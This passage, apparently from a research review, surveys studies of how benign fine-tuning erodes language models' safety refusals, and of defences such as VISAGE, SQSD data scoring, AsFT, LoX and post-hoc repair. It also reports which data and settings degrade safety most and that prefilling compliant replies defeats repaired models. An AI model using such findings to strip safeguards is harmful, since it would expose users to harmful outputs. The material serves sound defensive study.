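With full fine-tuning, the overlap score mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the safe ones. Bad medical advice and risky financial advice had overlap patterns similar to openly harmful data, and raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.65 and 3.82 respectively. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary-looking Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked because training on them breaks safety. This set raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, but the overlap score didn't clearly distinguish it from the safe datasets.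 This failure is serious because a provider would find such data particularly hard to spot by reading it.

With LoRA, there was no clear relation between overlap and harm. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't capture. In two LoRA runs, on dialogue summaries and on maths problems, Llama's harmfulness stayed at 1.10, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that damage is inevitable. The overlap score requires the finished weight change, so a provider can compute it before testing the new model's safety, but only after training it.

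### How benign fine-tuning changes the sharpness

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how curvature changes during alignment and again during benign fine-tuning. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already refuse most harmful requests, and gave some copies extra training in refusal. Then they fine-tuned all of them on Alpaca. For Llama, the ASR on harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' study, as judged by GPT-4o mini, was:

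| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Before | 100 examples, full fine-tuning | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |

The model with 256 extra safety examples was safer than the released one before fine-tuning but less safe afterwards, so a low initial ASR was evidently a poor predictor of the final ASR. LoRA gave real protection at 100 examples, but much of it was gone by 5,000.

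Guo and colleagues' curvature measurements partly support Peng and colleagues. The extra refusal training cut the highest safety curvature about a hundredfold in most layers, which fits the idea that an aligned model sits on the flat floor of a basin. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, most of the middle layers stayed flat, but the safety curvature of one weight matrix in the last layer rose by a factor of 11.2. In a comparison model trained to answer science questions, the curvature for that task rose by a factor of only about 1.2 in the same place.

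The flattening may partly reflect the model's familiarity with the prompts, and the later sharpening may be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues calculate curvature from the gradients of the probability that a model gives predetermined refusals, using prompts from the same dataset as the extra refusal training. These gradients shrink as a model learns its training examples and grow when it stops giving those answers.

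They also argue that fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognize harmful requests but stops that recognition from leading to a refusal. Their best evidence is that refusals are easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the reply with an apology cut the ASR of the most fragile Llama model from 85.7% to 34.9% with no further training.

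Another test, which copied the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one, is less convincing. This restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing, but the model computes its next word almost directly from that state, so copying it would restore the preference no matter where in the network the damage had occurred.

Both groups find that safety depends on a small number of directions, but they disagree about where the danger comes from. Springer and colleagues argue that the sharp directions are already present in the aligned model and that training bends towards them. They treat changes in the Fisher matrix during training as minor corrections. Guo and colleagues argue that alignment flattens the safety geometry and fine-tuning makes part of it sharp again.

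The two studies also differ on how much the choice of data matters. Springer and colleagues found that overlap scores varied widely between datasets. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, but full fine-tuning of Llama on them still produced attack success rates between 53% and 71%.

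## What the hypothesis offers to fine-tuning services and their users

Mapping a safety basin requires access to the weights, so the idea is most useful to companies that run fine-tuning services and to people who fine-tune open models. They could use it to estimate the risk beforehand, restrict the training, or repair the resulting model. Customers of a fine-tuning API can only choose their data, adjust any settings the service exposes, and test the finished model.

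### How services screen fine-tuning

According to Microsoft's documentation as of March 2025, its Azure service checks both the training data and the finished model. Azure scans the data during import. If it finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails. Azure then tells the customer which categories of harmful content it found, such as violence or self-harm, and doesn't charge for the job. After training, Azure tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

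OpenAI's customers describe similar checks. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected clean training files as unsafe without explaining why. In another, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer had retrained GPT-4.1 mini on an old dataset with the same settings, and the new model failed OpenAI's safety tests although the earlier one had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had since released a fix. These are only anecdotes, but they show how little customers learn from a pass or a fail, and a measure of the remaining safety margin would help them.

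Neither Microsoft's description of its checks nor these threads mention VISAGE or any other weight-space score, so they provide no evidence that either company uses one.

OpenAI is also leaving this market. It closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and, in July, to existing customers who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Customers' existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI also planned to shut down Evals, its platform for testing models, on November 30, 2026, and is directing customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

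### Scoring the model in advance

A provider could compute VISAGE once for each model it offers, using only a few thousand model replies and no customer data. The score would therefore be the same whether a customer uploads maths problems or harmful answers. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, training Llama 2 on only harmful data ruined its safety and training it on mixed data preserved it, but the model had the same score before training in both cases.

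Two later papers led by Thong Bach apply the score to models after fine-tuning. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, measured 21.1 for a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they had fine-tuned on Dolly, and 56.1 with their method for restoring safety. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach and other colleagues also scored the models before fine-tuning. They trained each model on 3,000 Dolly examples, selected by the size of their gradients, which reflects how strongly each example pulls on the weights:

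| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B: VISAGE | Qwen2.5-7B: ASR | Llama-3.1-8B: VISAGE | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 78.5 | 2.1 | 67.7 | 3.2 |
| Moderate gradients | 65.5 | 5.8 | 59.3 | 4.9 |
| Random selection | 57.0 | 12.7 | 52.8 | 9.8 |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4 | 48.9 | 15.1 |

They adjusted the range of noise for each model, so these scores aren't comparable with the 56.1.

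Within each model, VISAGE falls as the ASR rises, so it gives the same ranking as the simpler measure. Between the two models, however, Qwen had the higher VISAGE score before fine-tuning, yet it ended up less safe than Llama in all three runs. A provider would want an early warning to give the higher score to the model that stays safer, though the gaps are small and the different noise ranges make the starting scores hard to compare. Neither paper tests VISAGE as a forecast across many models.

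The second paper also notes that calculating VISAGE during training takes a lot of compute. VISAGE isn't differentiable either, so a training run can't optimise it directly.

### Scoring the data

The table above also shows how much the choice of examples affects safety, even within one benign dataset. Training on the examples with the largest gradients reduced safety the most. Many of these examples called for very short answers where the aligned model would have written long ones. Choosing examples with the smallest gradients kept models safer than choosing those with moderate gradients, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

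Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, look at the direction in which each example pulls. They fine-tune one copy of a model on harmful answers and train another to prefer safe ones. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives a danger direction and a safety direction. They then calculate how a single training step on an example z would change the weights, and compare that change with both directions:

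SQSD(z) = Σ (uₘ · dₘ − uₘ · sₘ)

Here uₘ is the change to weight matrix m, and dₘ and sₘ are the parts of the danger and safety directions for that matrix, all scaled to length one. The sum runs over the matrices that LoRA adjusts. A high score means the example moves the model more towards danger than towards safety. SQSD stands for "Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation".

To test the score, they ranked the examples in a dataset, took five sets of 1,000 from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. For Dolly, with a danger direction built from the BeaverTails dataset, the ASR was:

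| Risk score of the 1,000 examples | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 71.27 | 79.82 | 45.27 |
| High | 29.45 | 57.27 | 14.73 |
| Middle | 10.18 | 37.45 | 5.45 |
| Low | 7.27 | 5.27 | 2.55 |
| Lowest | 2.55 | 4.73 | 0.36 |

SQSD ordered the sets correctly in 10 of 12 tests, which covered three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction. A reward model, which rates the safety of an example's text without using the weights of the model being trained, separated the top and bottom sets almost as well, with an average gap of 43.8 points compared with 49.9 for SQSD. But it was less reliable for the sets in between, and put all five sets in order in only one of six tests.

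Wang and colleagues disagree with Bach's group about gradient size. When they didn't scale the gradients to length one, examples with short answers tended to get higher scores whether or not they did more damage. Training Qwen on the "highest-risk" set then gave an attack success rate of only 13.09%, compared with 71.27% with scaling.

SQSD scores also carry over between models. Scores from Qwen3-8B correctly ordered the sets for Qwen3-32B, with ASRs from 28.91% down to 2.00%. Scores from Llama also worked on Qwen, and vice versa. A provider could therefore score data with a smaller model than the one it offers. A customer might use an open model to check a dataset before uploading it, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this on a hosted model.

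Wang and colleagues also found some support for a basin along a real fine-tuning path. During training on 5,000 Dolly examples, Qwen3-8B at first moved quickly in the danger directions, while its safety rating fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. It then moved more slowly, but the rating fell below 1.0. Llama 3.1's rating fell more evenly when the model was trained on Alpaca, so a sudden drop doesn't always happen. The name "danger direction" may also be too strong. They obtained the direction by ordinary fine-tuning on questions and harmful answers, so movement along it may partly reflect learning to answer questions in the style of a dataset.

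### Restricting the direction of training

A provider that controls the training can try to keep the model away from dangerous directions. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this using the alignment direction, which runs from the base model to the aligned one. They found that Llama 2 stayed safe 13 times as far along this direction as along directions from harmful fine-tuning. For Qwen 2 and Gemma 2, the ratios were 44 and 67. They call this shape a "narrow safety basin".

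AsFT, short for "Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning", adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = task loss + λ‖Δθ⊥‖²

Δθ⊥ is the part of the weight change perpendicular to the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Movement along the alignment direction adds no penalty.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, most of which involved sorting news stories by topic. Between 0 and 20% of the examples were harmful. On average, AsFT cut the share of harmful answers from 21.52% to 4.08%, while accuracy on the news task went from 83.26% to 83.78%. With 20% harmful data, the share of harmful answers fell from 46.8% to 6.0%. The protection was weaker when the main task was school maths, where the share fell from 56.0% to 14.4%.

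The results are good, but the explanation for them is doubtful. Yang and colleagues treat the directions perpendicular to the alignment direction as the main source of danger, because harmful fine-tuning is almost exactly perpendicular to it, with an average cosine of 0.0006. But the same table shows that random directions are also nearly perpendicular to it, at about 89.5 degrees (a cosine of 0.0085). Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate a good deal of movement in random directions, so being perpendicular can't be what makes a direction harmful.

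The small cosines also change what the penalty does. At 0.0085 or less, the perpendicular part makes up more than 99.99% of a weight change's squared length. If benign updates are similar, AsFT penalises almost all movement, and may work mainly by keeping the model close to where it started. (The published formula can also be read as exempting a larger set of directions in each weight matrix, which would make the penalty more selective.)

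Yang and colleagues tried penalising movement along the alignment direction instead, and the share of harmful answers stayed high. But this penalty would have little effect if the model hardly moves in that direction. A better control would penalise total distance regardless of direction, but none of their six baselines does this. They also tested a version of AsFT for cases where the base model isn't available. It uses harmful data to find dangerous directions and steers training away from them. This version cut the average share of harmful answers from 14.8% to 9.0%, while ordinary AsFT reached 3.2%. One might expect the more targeted version to do better if avoiding specific dangerous directions were the whole explanation.

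### Taking smaller steps

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested a plain L2 penalty, which in this kind of work usually discourages distance from the starting weights. After full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7b-Chat on Dolly, the penalty lowered the ASR only from 15.96% to 14.42%, and on Alpaca it made no difference. This is evidence against distance as the explanation for AsFT's results, although the two studies used different training methods and data, and perhaps penalties of different strength.

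Their other results suggest that distance does matter, because models that had moved further from their original weights tended to have a higher ASR. Kim and colleagues reduced the ASR on Dolly to 4.62% by tuning the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined into each update. The model's score for following instructions rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10, so it hadn't stayed safe merely by learning less. LoRA brought the ASR down to 3.72%.

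Kim and colleagues argue that small batches and high learning rates pull a model out of its safety basin. If their runs were anything like those of Huanran Chen and colleagues, which covered only a tiny fraction of the radius of the basin found with random noise, they can't mean that basin. A more modest explanation fits both studies: the data largely determines the direction in which the model moves, and the settings determine how far it goes. Where a service lets customers choose these settings, larger batches and lower learning rates are among the few protections they can apply themselves. Some datasets may not need these precautions. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, left the ASR at 0%.

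Kim and colleagues lowered the ASR on Dolly further, to 2.70%, with a running average of the weights:

average at step t = η × (average at step t − 1) + (1 − η) × (weights at step t)

The 2.70% ASR came from setting η to 0.25. Raising η to 0.4 brought the ASR down to 0%, but the score for following instructions fell to 3.29. The average starts from the original model and is meant to preserve its safety. But with η = 0.25, the original weights' share of the average shrinks by three quarters at every step and falls below one millionth after ten steps. The printed formula therefore hardly explains the improvement, and the actual procedure may have been different. Anyone who has both sets of weights can also mix the original weights back into the fine-tuned model. This method is easier to understand, and it also lowered the ASR while ability stayed fairly steady.

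### Moving the model before fine-tuning

Developers who release open weights can't control how others train them, but they can change the model first. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, push an aligned model further in the direction that alignment has already moved it. For each weight matrix, they subtract the base weights from the aligned ones. They then use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components ranked by size, to find the strongest directions in the difference:

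new weights = aligned weights + α · Projₖ(aligned weights − base weights)

Projₖ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the k strongest directions. Perin and colleagues aligned a Llama-2-7B model themselves and found that six directions were enough to reproduce its safety. With α = 1.25, the alignment change in those directions became 2.25 times as large. The method needs no further training. This was the ASR after later fine-tuning:

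| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 11 | 0 |
| Dolly | 52 | 7 |
| Alpaca | 32 | 9 |
| Harmful examples | 63 | 9 |
| Identity-shifting examples | 84.3 | 42.3 |

Accuracy on the maths problems fell by only 0.6 points. But LoX was less effective on other models. In a Llama model aligned with about a third as much data, LoX raised the ASR after identity-shifting training from 69.3% to 81.3%. It made little difference to Mistral when the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca. Pushing the weights too far made models write nonsense. Longer training on Dolly at a higher learning rate also weakened the protection, though the most helpful model from those runs still had an ASR of 33% with LoX, compared with 60% without it.

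Perin and colleagues plotted a safety landscape with the LoX direction on one axis and the average of two real fine-tuning directions on the other. The aligned model lay in a narrow valley, and benign fine-tuning could move it out. LoX moved the model to a flatter region further from the edge, where it stayed safe after similar fine-tuning. This plot is more useful to a provider than one along random directions, because it shows the distance to the edge in a direction that fine-tuning takes. But to draw one in advance, the provider would have to guess what customers will train on.

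### Repairing the model afterwards

Bach and colleagues' restoration method starts from the fine-tuned model. It uses one set of harmful examples and another of ordinary examples on which the model should keep performing well. The basic update is

Δθ = H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient that makes the harmful examples less probable, and H is the curvature of the loss on the ordinary examples. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the update in directions where a small change would hurt ordinary performance and allows larger changes in flat directions. Computing H in full would be far too expensive, so Bach and colleagues approximate its inverse and change only the LoRA weights.

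After fine-tuning on Dolly, the repair cut the share of harmful answers from 25.5% to 3.0% in Llama 3.1, from 24.7% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5 and from 21.4% to zero in Llama 2. Bach and colleagues argue that the repair is possible because fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it. Their main evidence is that losses on harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.99 in four of six models. But a correlation stays the same if every loss falls by the same amount, so a high correlation does not rule out a general decline in caution.

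The rise in VISAGE from 21.1 to 56.1 shows that the repaired Qwen model tolerates more random noise in its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights in a particular direction, so the rise is poor evidence that the repair would survive another round of it. The repaired models also remained vulnerable to some attacks. When the researchers supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, the repaired Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% without the repair and 47.4% before fine-tuning.

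### Reading safety scores alongside capability

All these comparisons rely on safety scores, which can be misleading if a fine-tuned model has also lost some of its abilities. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five benign datasets, then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Two of the datasets called for answers of a single letter or word, and some models then answered the safety questions the same way. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The most accurate version of Qwen3-4B trained on science multiple-choice questions had a harmfulness rate of 48.74%, up from 27.01% before fine-tuning. The researchers attribute such large swings to incoherent replies and unreliable grading. AsFT's main results could have a similar problem, because they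 come from a model trained to name news categories.

A model's measured safety also depends on the test. After training on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another. The earlier paper *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) covered 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, substantially changed the measured safety.

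Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing training settings by how well the model does its intended task, and reporting the perplexity of its replies next to its safety score. They show why with SafeLoRA, an earlier method that projects fine-tuning updates onto the alignment direction if they differ too much from it. With ordinary LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B solved 68.46% of the maths problems and gave harmful answers to 6.93% of the unsafe questions. The safest SafeLoRA version cut harmful answers to 2.50%, but its accuracy dropped to 49.73%. Another version solved 67.78% of the problems and gave harmful answers to 3.18% of the unsafe questions. A provider looking only at safety would pick the 2.50% version, losing 18 points of accuracy to reduce harmful answers by a further 0.7 points.
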